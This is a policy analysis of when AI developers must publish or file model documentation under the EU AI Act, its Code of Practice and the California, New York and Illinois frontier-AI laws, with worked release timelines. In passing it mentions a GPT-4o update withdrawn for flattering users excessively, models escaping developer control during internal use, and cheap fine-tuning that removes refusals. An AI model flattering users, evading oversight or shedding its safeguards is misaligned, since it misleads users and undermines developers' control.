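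The drafters expected the Safety and Security chapter to cover between 5 and 15 companies at a time. Soder and Prović note that roughly 33 models were above the compute threshold in July 2025, and call the difference a notable discrepancy. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because one company can have several models on the market. A few signatories make most of the systems that the public has heard of.

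### How OpenAI wrote the deadlines into its procedure

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI explained how its practices match the code as enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out the procedure. This document is both the company's safety framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the separate framework that OpenAI keeps for the EU.

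In the section on model reporting, OpenAI says that it records the results of its risk assessments in a Model Report, and that California calls this document a transparency report. But the two documents have different readers and contents under their respective rules, so OpenAI presumably prepares more than one version. OpenAI also says it publishes details of the assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". This is a firmer statement about when the public will see them than anything in the code, though OpenAI doesn't say how much detail it will publish.

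On updates, OpenAI's wording is close to the code's but gives the company slightly more room.

| Point | Code of Practice | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Provide the AI Office with an updated report | "Determine whether to update" the report |
| Exception for an unchanged model | Capabilities, tendencies and the model's tools and other means of acting have not changed | Capabilities "have not materially changed" |
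| Exception for a replacement | The company will place a more capable model on the market in less than a month | It plans to release one in less than a month |
| Exception for a similarly safe model | Must hold for each risk identified | Refers to the code's test without repeating "each risk" |

The two columns would usually lead to the same result. Both call for an update if a model has gained a lot of ability in six months, and neither does if it is about to be replaced. They could differ if OpenAI gave an existing model access to customers' email accounts without retraining it. The model's capabilities might be the same, but it could now do harm in new ways. OpenAI could not use the exception for an unchanged model under the code but arguably could under its own wording, although another passage in its framework calls for an update if new uses or integrations materially increase the risk.

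The document omits several of the code's deadlines. It does not state when OpenAI will first give the AI Office a Model Report, and it mentions neither the five business days for passing on updates nor the 15 for a permitted delay. These omissions aren't evidence that OpenAI misses the deadlines, because the document is a summary, the fuller framework may contain them, and OpenAI accepted them by signing the code. But to check whether OpenAI had met them, a reader would have to find the deadlines in the code and would also need the AI Office's records.

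## Which event starts the duty to document

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a developer must publish its report by the time it first lets an outsider use the model. In the EU, the report is due by the time the model is first supplied commercially on the EU market. Neither event has to be a public launch, so an invited preview for a single customer can start the duty. Internal use does not start the duty in the three states, but whether it can in the EU is unsettled.

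### "Deploy" in the three state laws

AGORA's text of SB 53 defines "deploy" as giving a third party access to a frontier model for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The texts from the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly use the same words.

The definition is easy to meet because it sets no minimum number of recipients and doesn't mention payment, so a free trial for one company is enough. It also leaves out the word "public", which was central to the argument about the 2023 pledge. Because the test is availability, the duty starts when the customer receives working access, even if nobody there logs in until later.

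"Third party" is less clear, since none of the three definitions explains it. The term clearly includes unrelated customers and excludes employees, but a sister company under the same owner could be either. The laws include affiliates' revenue in the test for whether a developer is large, but the definition of "deploy" doesn't mention affiliates. A conglomerate that let its delivery business run on a new model for a month before launch could argue that the model had never left the group. The argument would be weaker if the delivery firm's customers dealt with the model directly, because those customers are outside the group.

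New York's law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. The California and Illinois rules on transparency reports contain no such limit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) interprets all three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the state, wherever the developer is based. The difference in wording would matter mainly for a small preview. If all its customers were in Texas and the developer had no connection with New York, New York's duty might not start until the public launch.

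The disclosure statement that New York and Illinois require from 2027 can be due earlier, during training, because a large frontier developer needs one on file even to "develop" a frontier model in either state.

### Testers and the "primary purpose" exception

All three laws exclude access that a developer gives a third party for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model. Without this exception, a developer would have to publish its report before outside testers could start the work the report is supposed to summarise.

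Illinois adds "researching" to the exception. If a university group wanted to study how an unreleased model stores facts, without judging whether the model is fit for release, giving the group access would plainly not be deployment in Illinois. In California and New York, the developer would have to describe the study as evaluation or development to use the exception. In all three states, the exception covers only work on the model itself. Giving a drug company access to an unreleased model to design molecules would be deployment even in Illinois, because the company would be using the model as a research tool rather than studying the model itself.

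The laws don't specify whether the developer's purpose or the recipient's counts. Suppose a developer gives a bank early access to find out how well the model handles real accounts, and the bank accepts because it wants its accounts done. Because the exception depends on the "primary" purpose, access can still qualify if the recipient gets a little useful work done, but adding a feedback form isn't enough to make it qualify. A court would probably look at whether the bank paid, relied on the output or could build the model into its own products, and whether the developer set test tasks and collected the results.

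"Developing" is open to broader interpretation than "evaluating". In 2025 Google defended the missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model an experimental release that it would improve with feedback. Under SB 53, a company could similarly argue that it gave people access mainly to develop the model. This argument might work for a dozen engineers at partner firms who report faults every day, but it would be very hard to sustain for a product open to hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom only want answers to their questions.

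### "Placing on the market" in the EU

The AI Act's trigger is "placing on the market", a term taken from the EU's general rules on products. It means the first "making available" of a model on the Union market. "Making available" means supplying the model for distribution or use there "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays.

| Element | "Deploy" in the state laws | "Placing on the market" in the AI Act |
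|---|---|---|
| Act | Making the model available | Supplying it for the first time |
| Recipient | A third party | Not specified |
| Purpose | Use, modification, copying or combination with other software | Distribution or use |
| Commercial setting | Not required | Required, but the supply can be free |
| Place | Not part of the definition | The Union market |
| Testers | Excluded if development or evaluation is the primary purpose; Illinois adds research | No exception in the definition itself |

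In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) gives nine examples of placing a model on the market. Eight are ways of reaching customers: a software library, an application programming interface (API, which lets other companies' software use the model), a public download, a physical copy, a cloud service, a copy on the customer's own machines, a chatbot on a website and a phone app. The ninth concerns use inside the company. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission says they will guide enforcement.

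None of the examples requires the model to be open to everyone. The Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its handbook on product rules, which treats placing on the market as a transaction. According to extracts in EDANA's *The Implementation of the General Product Safety Regulation*, a guide for makers of nonwoven fabrics, there must be an offer or agreement between at least two persons, and a product that a company makes for its own use normally doesn't count. A contract with one German carmaker would therefore be enough. Because the extracts mention an offer, the duty might start before the carmaker can use the model, though the Act's own word, "supply", suggests that it starts on the day the carmaker gets access.

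A model launched outside the EU can still reach the EU market through another company's product. For online sales, the main test in the Blue Guide is whether the offer targets end users in the EU, according to the law firm CMS. An American launch would probably not count as an EU launch merely because someone in Lisbon disguised their location and signed up. But if an American software company builds the model into a product and sells that product in France, the model is on the EU market under the Commission's guidelines. Its developer is then responsible for the documents, unless it has excluded EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the software company takes over the developer's duties. A developer that wants to choose its own EU launch date should therefore write the exclusion into its contracts.

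The two-week period for notifying the Commission of systemic risk can start before the main training run, since the Commission expects developers to have estimated the model's total training compute by then. In the notice, developers give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they reached it. The Commission also expects developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which it considers to start with that training run. The AI Office may therefore know that a model is coming months before the first employee uses it, without knowing what the model can do.

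### When a developer uses its own model

Developers often sell a product without releasing the model behind it. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model also counts as placed on the market when the developer builds it into their own system and sells that system or puts it "into service". A company that offers only a chatbot therefore still has to document the underlying model.

The recital then exempts a developer's own model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Conversely, under the Commission's ninth example, internal use counts as placing on the market if it is essential to such a product or service or affects the rights of people in the EU.

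A model that summarises staff meetings probably stays within the exemption, and one that ranks job applicants for the Dublin office probably doesn't. It is harder to say whether the exemption covers a new model that staff use to write code for a chatbot customers already pay for. The developer can argue that its engineers could have written the code themselves, only more slowly. An official could answer that the service now depends on the model's work.

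The next sentence of the recital states that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. This could mean that these models never qualify for the internal-use exemption, or only that they carry their extra duties once they are on the market. The Commission's example slightly supports the second reading, because it applies the same test to internal use of every general-purpose model. But the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so they don't settle which reading is correct.

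Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memo for the AI safety group Apollo Research, says it is an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but argues that it does in most cases. The argument relies on the phrase "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system for the company's "own use in the Union". One objection is that the Act uses this phrase for AI systems, while the duties at issue here apply to developers of models. Apollo Research replies that staff use a model inside a system with tools and permissions, and that Recital 97 treats a model built into such a system as placed on the market.

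This reply is reasonable, but it would leave the exemption for internal processes covering very little, since almost any internal use involves some kind of system. It also depends on a recital, which helps to interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. The words "in the Union" also limit the argument based on own use, which wouldn't cover a company whose staff use the model only in San Francisco, although Pistillo also examines arguments based on where the system's output is used.

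A further exception covers models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act leaves them out of its definition of a general-purpose model, though the recital narrows the exception to models used for that "sole purpose". A developer could claim the exception while it uses a model only to help design a successor, but the claim would become much weaker once its legal department started using the same model to draft contracts.

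### One release under every rule

Suppose that in 2027, when all three state laws apply, a Californian company with revenue of more than $500 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The company has signed every pledge and the EU code. On day 0 its staff start using the model for programming, and on day 30 it gives outside red-teamers access. On day 60 a dozen American companies buy access for their own work. The public gets the model on day 75 outside the EU and on day 90 in the EU.

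The table shows whether each event is the one to which the rule ties its duty.

| Rule | Day 0: internal use | Day 30: red-teamers | Day 60: paying partners | Day 75: public outside the EU | Day 90: EU access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledge, 2023 | No | No | Arguable | Yes | Already triggered |
| Hiroshima code | No | No | Arguable | Yes | Already triggered |
| Seoul commitments (risk assessment only) | Arguable | No | Arguable | Yes | Already triggered |
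| California SB 53 | No | No | Yes, almost certainly | Already triggered | Already triggered |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | Yes, if the model has a link to New York | Yes, at the latest | Already triggered |
| Illinois Act | No | No | Yes, almost certainly | Already triggered | Already triggered |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguable | Almost certainly not | No, unless a partner brings the model to the EU | No, with the same exception | Yes |

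The three pledges set no deadline for publishing a report, even where the answer in the table is "yes". The Seoul row concerns the promise to assess risks before deployment, the only part of that text tied to a release. The White House Accord of September 2026 is not in the table because it doesn't require a public report on any model.

The answers under state law for day 30 are the most certain, because red-teaming is evaluation in the ordinary sense. The EU answer is nearly as certain, even though the definition has no exception for testers. Signatories of the code must finish their risk assessment before they place a model on the market, and they couldn't use outside testers for it if giving them access counted as placing the model on the market.

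On day 60 the partners are paying for access and using the model in their own work, so the company would have trouble describing them as evaluators. It would have a better case if the partners had free access for two weeks and used the model only for tasks the company had set.

A single partner can change the EU answer for day 60. If one of the dozen partners were in Berlin, the Model Report would be due that day, 30 days before the planned EU launch. The report could also be due before the launch if an American partner sold a product containing the model to German customers on day 70 and the contract didn't exclude the EU.

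Suppose the company publishes its system card on day 75, with the public launch. The card is on time under a narrow reading of "public releases" in the 2023 pledge, but it is 15 days late in California and Illinois, and probably in New York. The company still has 15 days to send the Model Report to the EU's AI Office, which it must do even though the card is already public.

The June 2026 executive order concerns access rather than documents. Under it, officials could have the model from day 30 if the 30 days count back from the partners' access, or from day 45 if they count back from the public launch.

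### The limited releases of 2026

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 in June and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in October were limited releases similar to day 60 of the example. California's SB 53 was the only one of the state laws in effect at the time, and it applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Crowell & Moring reported in July that only a handful of models had passed that threshold. These three probably passed it, but training compute is hard to confirm from outside.

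Under California's law, Anthropic's report on Mythos was fairly clearly due by the time the first customer got access in April for purposes other than evaluation, whatever Anthropic planned for a general release. Anthropic restricted the model to selected customers, but they were third parties, and the word "Preview" in the name has no legal effect. A company that runs Mythos over its own code to find vulnerabilities, the use that drew attention to the model, is testing the code and not Mythos. This weakens Anthropic's best argument for a later deadline, which would be that the customers were evaluating the model.

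Whether the GPT-5.6 preview started the duty depends on who received the model. Access for government testers falls within the exception. Access for businesses that use the model in their work does not, even if there are only a few and the government has approved each one. A federal agency that used the preview in its own operations would be a harder case. The definition of "deploy" has no exception for government customers, so the agency is arguably a third party. If so, the developer would have to publish a report, with national security redactions where necessary. If OpenAI's first recipients included any ordinary customer, the duty started when that customer got access in June.

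Google said in 2025 that model cards came with the production launch, and Gemini 4 Carbon tests that position. SB 53 doesn't let a company wait that long if selected users already have the model for their own purposes. Google could still rely on the exception if it chose those users mainly to test Carbon and treated them as testers. The terms of access would help settle this, particularly whether users could rely on the model's output at work or build products with it.

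In the EU, each answer depends on whether any early users were on the EU market. A customer with its head office in New York and engineers in Munich would make it arguable that the duty had started, and an EU company with a contract for commercial access would very probably start it. If there was such a customer, the developer had to give the AI Office a Model Report at the preview, since all three companies have signed the code. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026, so Carbon was the only one of the three released with those powers in force.

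### Should internal use start the duty?

The main argument for an earlier trigger is that some of the worst harms can happen before a model is released. Someone can steal its weights from the company's servers, or the model can evade its developer's control while only employees are using it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model.

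Internal use can also last a long time. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it, and that a developer may never release a model. In that case, none of the three state laws ever requires the transparency report, however dangerous the model is. Researchers worry most about internal use for AI research, in which a company uses its best model to design the next one, because capabilities might then grow too fast for people to check. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out SB 53, lists this among the problems the state still has to address.

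One objection to starting the duty at any internal use is the amount of reporting it would require. A company launches a flagship model a few times a year, but it produces trial versions constantly, and staff may use some of them for only an afternoon. The company would have to write reports even on versions it abandoned the next day.

SB 53 already requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they review risk assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". A legislature could make extensive internal use the trigger, which would exclude trials that last only an afternoon. It would have to define "extensively", perhaps by the number of employees with access or the computing time they use. The extra work would be mostly writing, since large developers already have to assess internal risks under their frameworks. That work would grow as more models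 are covered. Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above the states' threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Secrecy is a more serious objection, at least to a public report. In the worked example, if the company published a report on day 0, rivals would learn what it had built 75 days before the launch. Thieves would also learn which weights were worth stealing while the company was still improving its security. Redactions would help only a little, because publishing any report would reveal that there was a new model.

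A confidential report avoids most of this problem, and the state laws already require companies to send officials regular confidential summaries of internal-use risk. But these summaries can arrive too late. On the default three-month schedule, officials might not receive an assessment made on day 1 until about day 90, two weeks after the model's public release. If the start of extensive internal use triggered the report, officials would get the same information before the release.

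A report written on day 0 may also rest on incomplete evidence, because the developer may not have finished its tests and the model may still change. Later training could make the model better at cyberattacks, and later safeguards could make it refuse to carry them out, so by launch day an early report could understate or overstate the risk. Singer and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for lawmakers, who may lock in bad policies if they act too soon and leave society exposed if they wait. The problem is smaller for a developer, which can correct a report much more easily than a legislature can amend a law. The developer also has to decide on day 0 whether the model is safe enough for its staff to use, and it could send officials whatever evidence it used for that decision.

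These objections are much stronger against a public report than a confidential one. The public also has less use for an early report than officials do. A hospital can't buy a model that only the developer's staff can use, so it loses little by waiting until outsiders get access. Officials could use an early report to ask about security or press for more tests. The better rule would therefore require a confidential report when extensive internal use begins and a public one by the first outside use.

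That rule would still give the public no information about a model that never goes on sale. A legislature could require a short public summary after, say, six months of extensive internal use, when the evidence would be more mature and the information less valuable to rivals. If Pistillo's reading of the AI Act prevailed, the EU would already have the confidential half of this arrangement, because signatories would have to send the AI Office a Model Report as soon as they began using a covered model internally.

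## When an updated model needs new documentation

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer first releases a frontier model, and also when it deploys "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. New York and Illinois adopted the same wording. California left the phrase undefined. Each large developer has to set and publish its own test, and these range from a two-part test at Google to xAI's list of occasions on which it "may" check a model again.

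A rule about releases works best for products that stay the same after launch, but AI models change. A developer can train a model further, let it reason for longer before answering, connect it to new tools or loosen the filters that block dangerous requests, often without telling customers. Full reports on every change would give readers too much to read, but exempting every small change could leave a model very different from the one its system card describes. Suppose each of ten updates makes a model 3% better at finding flaws in software. The total gain is about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34), but a developer that compares each version only with the previous one never sees a gain of more than 3%. To detect the cumulative change, it has to compare each version with the last one it reported on.

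### California lets each developer choose the test

The AGORA text of SB 53 defines twelve terms, but "substantially modified" is not one of them. The closest it comes to a definition is a requirement that a large frontier developer describe in its safety framework how it "determines when its frontier models are substantially modified enough to require disclosures".

That duty covers only large developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must still publish the seven items of product information for a substantially modified version. But it does not need a framework, so it may never have to explain what it thinks "substantially modified" means.

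It is also unclear whether a large developer's own test legally determines which updates are substantial. The developer must describe its test and follow it, but the statute doesn't make the result final. If a company set an absurdly high threshold, California's attorney general could argue that an update below it was still substantial in the ordinary sense of the word. The company would answer that the legislature deliberately left the judgment to developers, and that argument would have some force, given how much else SB 53 leaves to the framework. A company that ignored its own test would have a much weaker defence, because it would have broken its framework as well as the reporting rule.

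From January 2027, New York will require large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle modifications, so a framework that barely mentions them will become riskier. California may also require more detail. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state faces in implementing SB 53.

### What the developers have published

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains the clearest test. Google assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first deploying it externally. It treats a later version as substantially modified if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes the gain "could materially undermine the justification" for accepting the model's risks.

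Google checks each new version of a model after every round of post-training, the training that follows the main run, to see whether it has improved. It looks at the version's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks, and it may also run quick versions of its danger tests. It compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, so small gains across several versions would add up.

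The requirement about the justification is the weak point. A model that starts far below Google's danger levels could become much better at hacking without getting near them. Google could then conclude that its justification still held and publish nothing new, although a bank that relied on the old system card might well want to know about the change.

Meta's test is broader. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new version of the company's framework, published in April 2026. Under this *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta publishes a "preparedness report" on any frontier model it has trained from scratch. It also publishes one for a significant update that crosses a risk threshold or takes substantially more computing than the total used for the last version with a published report. Changes such as new tools or speech input also require a report if they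 materially increase the model's capabilities in dangerous areas. Any one of these conditions is enough, so a large gain in hacking ability could require a report even if the model stayed well below the risk threshold.

SB 53 requires publication by deployment, but Meta promises the report "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment" and "as appropriate". Meta also tests new versions on a limited percentage of a product's users. It promises a preliminary assessment if such a version is likely to be more capable in a catastrophic risk area than earlier ones, but publishes the report only with the wider release. If 5% of an app's 100 million users got a substantially modified version, 5 million people would have it before Meta published a report. Meta could call the test an evaluation rather than a deployment, but that would be hard to defend with so many ordinary users.

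OpenAI uses one public document for California and the EU, but the document's triggers for updating a report cover only models subject to the EU AI Act, and OpenAI gives no test for California's phrase. The nearest thing is a paragraph on "light touch" evaluations, which OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have materially changed. It uses them to decide whether it needs more safeguards or a new version of the report. OpenAI doesn't commit to applying the European triggers in California, though it is reasonable to assume that it does.

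The December 2025 version of xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* has no test either. In it, xAI offers benchmark results to "relevant audiences" upon "new major releases" but doesn't explain "major". In the 2026 version, which replaced it, xAI promises a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. In between, it may run smaller evaluations when it releases an updated model, when a serious incident happens, when new uses materially increase risk, or when its reasons for accepting the risks have materially changed. The wording is close to OpenAI's and also omits California's phrase. xAI says it will document the results but doesn't promise to publish them.

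Anthropic announced its SB 53 framework shortly before the law took effect. The announcement describes the dangers the framework covers and the company's practice of releasing system cards with new models. It doesn't explain how large an update must be to need a new card, and those criteria belong in the framework.

In the announcement, Anthropic called for a federal law requiring developers to update system cards "if models are substantially modified", the phrase California had left undefined. Six months later, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposed a system card whenever a developer releases a covered model or adds "a major new capability", and a risk report at least every six months. The newer wording is easier to apply to a sudden change than to steady improvement, which the regular risk report would have to cover.

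The table applies each company's wording to three invented updates and asks whether a new or updated report would follow.

| Test | Training makes the model much better at hacking, but still far from the danger level | The company connects the model to users' email without retraining it | The company gives a cheaper, equally capable version a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Probably not | Unclear, as the test concerns the model's capabilities | No |
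| Meta | Yes | Yes, if the tool materially increases dangerous capabilities | Only if Meta trained it from scratch |
| OpenAI, for the EU | Perhaps | Yes, if it materially increases risk | No |
| xAI | Perhaps, after an optional check | Perhaps, after an optional check | Unlikely |
| Anthropic's proposal for a law | Yes, if this is a "major new capability" | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if it counts as releasing a covered model |

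The answers differ most for the hacking update, which matters most to safety. None of the tests sets a numerical threshold for how large a change has to be. More broadly, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the companies' fuller frameworks still sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and a clear account of who decides.

### The definition California already had

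California already had a law that defined substantial modification when its legislators passed SB 53. AB 2013, enacted in 2024, requires developers to publish documentation on the data they used to train a generative AI system before they make the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians. The duty covers systems released since the start of 2022, according to the legislature's digest of SB 53.

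Under AB 2013, a substantial modification is a new version, new release or other update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, including the results of retraining or fine-tuning. An update that made a chatbot far better at writing poetry would probably qualify, because the definition doesn't require the change to make the system more dangerous. The definition also covers the whole system or service rather than just the model, so connecting a chatbot to email would more easily count.

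If SB 53 had borrowed this definition, Google couldn't have added its condition about the justification for accepting risks, and the hacking update in the table would need a report. Developers would also have to publish more reports, some on changes with no bearing on catastrophic risk. "Materially" would still require judgment, but a court could apply one standard to every company. A lawyer could still ask a court to read the older definition into SB 53, but the likely reply is that legislators knew about it and chose to have developers describe their own tests instead.

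Defining when an update needs documentation doesn't guarantee a separate document for each model. At the end of its 2025 framework, xAI published a single AB 2013 disclosure covering eight models, from Grok 1 to Grok 4.1. It gives one general description of the training data and lists the same approximate training start date, September 2024, for four of the models (Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast). It doesn't show how the training data differed from one model to another.

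### The EU: one model, one life cycle

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start from a different question, which is whether an update creates a new model at all. If the same provider does the work, the answer is usually no. A model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later training by the provider or on its behalf belongs to the same life cycle, whether it happens before or after the model goes on the market. The provider therefore updates its existing documents instead of starting again. (The same idea affects models that were on sale before the Act's duties began in August 2025.)

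xAI's filings show how this works. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) is marked as version 1 and gives 14 July 2026 as the date the model went on the EU market. xAI then made Grok 4.6 by further training a saved copy of Grok 4.5, partly on anonymised records of work in the coding tool Cursor. It filed the new information as an update to the older model's summary, under the title xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 update for Grok 4.6*. In California, the same release would raise the question of whether Grok 4.6 was a substantially modified Grok 4.5, assuming that both passed the compute threshold.

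Life cycles prevent a provider from treating a new name as a new model, or from leaving later training out of the record. But a long life cycle can hide a lot of change, so the Code of Practice has its own triggers for updating the Model Report. Signatories must update it when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the model's risks. The code's examples include:

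- a condition that the company itself had named as one that would defeat its justification
- a material change in what the model can do or tends to do, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer
- a material change in how people use the model or in the systems that contain it
- a serious incident or near miss
- new evidence that the original tests were unreliable

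The six-monthly update for a company's most capable models is a backstop for gradual changes that set off none of these.

Google's test for California closely resembles the code's general trigger in its language about materially undermining the justification, but it is narrower because it also requires a gain in capability. An update that made a model more willing to help an attacker but no more capable could trigger a new report under the code without being a substantial modification under Google's definition.

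### When another company modifies the model

Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. Treating all of them as providers would impose heavy legal duties on even a small firm that had trained a model to write insurance letters. Under the guidelines, a company therefore becomes the provider of a model it modifies only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat it as an indication of such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

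If a model's developer used 3 × 10^25 operations, the line is at 1 × 10^25. Another company that modifies the model with 0.8 × 10^25 operations (about 27% of the original amount) does not become a provider, but one that uses 1.2 × 10^25 (40%) does. Because the original model was above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, the new provider would also take on the duties for systemic-risk models. Its ordinary technical documentation could cover only what it had changed, such as new sources of training data.

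The answer can change if the modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate how much compute went into the original model. The guidelines then replace that figure with the systemic-risk threshold for a model of this kind, 10^25. One third of that is about 0.33 × 10^25, so the company that used 0.8 × 10^25 would now exceed the limit. This gives original developers' customers a good reason to ask for the compute figure, which the code's documentation form reserves for the AI Office.

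A modifier might also try to split the work into rounds that each stay under the threshold. Two rounds of 0.8 × 10^25, for example, add up to 1.6 × 10^25, which is well over it. Officials have good reason to add up rounds that form part of one project, because the rule would otherwise be easy to avoid.

The more basic weakness is that a modifier can remove a model's safeguards with very little training. In this example, a run of 10^22 operations would be about 0.03% of the original compute, far below one third, and could still be enough to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. The Commission can correctly reply that the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the change was significant. But a company that relied on the published figure would have a strong complaint if officials ignored it.

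California may leave a wider gap. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a start-up spends 10^25 operations modifying a downloadable model that another company trained with 2 × 10^26. On the most natural reading, the start-up isn't a frontier developer, because its own computing falls below the threshold. The original developer isn't deploying the modified version, so apparently nobody has to report on it. The start-up wouldn't be a provider under the EU rule either, since it used only 5% of the original compute.

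### How later training can make a model a frontier model

When a company trains its own model further, California adds the computing power used to that of the original run, so a model can start below the threshold and cross it after release.

Suppose a large company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and releases it in March. That is below the 10^26 threshold, so SB 53 requires no transparency report. Over the summer the company adds 3 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the company must publish a report by the time it deploys the new version, even though the reinforcement learning alone was far below the threshold.

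The company can't avoid the documentation requirement by arguing that the modification was insubstantial, because that question arises only for "an existing frontier model", and the March version wasn't one. The September version is best understood as a new frontier model, even though customers have known the model since March. Otherwise, a developer could release every model just below the threshold and train it past the threshold afterwards, and the clause on later training would have little effect.

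If this is the company's first model above the threshold, the duties also begin before September. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training with the intention of passing the threshold, which here was at the beginning of the summer at the latest. If it planned the whole programme in advance, it arguably became one before the March release.

After September, a different test applies because the model is already a frontier model. If the company adds another 0.5 × 10^25 operations in November, it has to determine whether the new version is substantially modified under its own framework. The law uses total compute only to determine whether a model is covered, so the added operations do not by themselves require a new report.

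Separate versions of one base model are harder to classify. If the company had used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to make a chat version and another 1.5 × 10^25 to make a coding version, it would have used 11 × 10^25 in total, but only 9.5 × 10^25 for each finished model, including the base. Under the most natural reading of SB 53, only the training behind each model counts, so both versions would fall outside the law.

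### Compute, capability or name?

A compute test for modifications would be as easy to apply in advance as the thresholds, and an auditor could check the records afterwards. Anthropic's voluntary safety policy of October 2024 combined a compute test with a time-based one. It called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

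But compute is a poor guide to danger. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that DeepSeek's latest models fell below California's threshold, although government testers found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Compute is an even worse guide for updates, because a change such as connecting a model to email can add risk without any training. Defenders of compute thresholds can answer that a large increase need only prompt the developer to run tests, without proving that the model is more dangerous. That answer works for large training runs, but changes that use little or no training compute need a separate trigger.

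A capability test is closer to what readers want to know. Its main problem is that the developer chooses the tests, runs them and decides whether the result is "material", while it has a launch to finish. It can also miss an ability by not trying hard enough to bring it out. Outsiders provide some check, since they can run public benchmarks on the old and new versions and dispute a claim that nothing changed. Once the company withdraws the old version, they need records of earlier tests to make the comparison.

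A test based only on capability also misses changes in behaviour. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users excessively. Flattery isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, but the episode shows that a model can change in ways that matter without becoming more capable. A good test would therefore also cover changes in the model's tendencies and safeguards, as the EU code does.

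The GPT-4o episode also counts against using a new version name as the trigger for documentation, since the name stayed the same throughout. Anyone can see a name change, but marketing departments choose the names. A developer could avoid reports by never changing the name, or have to write one for a cheaper model that does nothing new. Most large updates will probably get a new name anyway, because companies have commercial reasons to announce improvements and software firms want to know which version they are building on. A new name is therefore a useful trigger for disclosure, but it should not be the only one.

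The best rule would probably give most weight to changes in capability and behaviour, measured against the last version with a full report. A large increase in compute, a new tool or a new name would require the developer to check for such changes. If the developer decided against a new report, it could publish a dated paragraph explaining why the old one still applied. The hospital with the March system card would then know whether anyone had checked the version it was using in September.

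## How the rules treat models released before they applied

GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 were all released before any of the binding duties to document new models took effect. The EU gives providers of such models until 2 August 2027 to comply. California does not require a transparency report on a model deployed before January 2026 unless the developer deploys a substantially modified version.

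### August 2025, August 2026 and August 2027

Article 111(3) of the EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models "placed on the market before 2 August 2025" until 2 August 2027 to take the necessary steps to comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 111*). The deadline depends on when a model reached the EU market, regardless of when it was trained. A model that finished training in May 2025 but first reached EU customers in September does not get the extra time, even if it was already in use in the United States that summer.

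Three dates therefore matter:

- Since 2 August 2025, the duties have applied to any model that a provider places on the EU market from that day on.
- Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those duties, including with fines.
- By 2 August 2027, providers must also comply for their older models.

"Grace period" can mean two different things, which is one reason people confuse these dates. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* uses the phrase for the year up to August 2026, during which the Commission could not yet enforce the rules. The law firm Slaughter and May uses it for the two years that providers of older models get. During the year before enforcement, a provider that released a new model without the required documents was already breaking the law. Another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, warned in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025) of an immediate risk of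 private lawsuits over modified models that did not comply.

Suppose a provider finished a model in July 2025, using 3 × 10^25 training operations, and could launch it in the EU on either Friday 1 August or Monday 4 August.

| Date | If it launched on 1 August 2025 | If it launched on 4 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch day | No documents due | Technical documentation, copyright policy and training summary due |
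| 16 August 2025 | Nothing due | Last day to notify the Commission of systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Nothing due, so nothing to enforce | The Commission can fine the provider if it still does not comply |
| 2 August 2027 | Everything due | No change |

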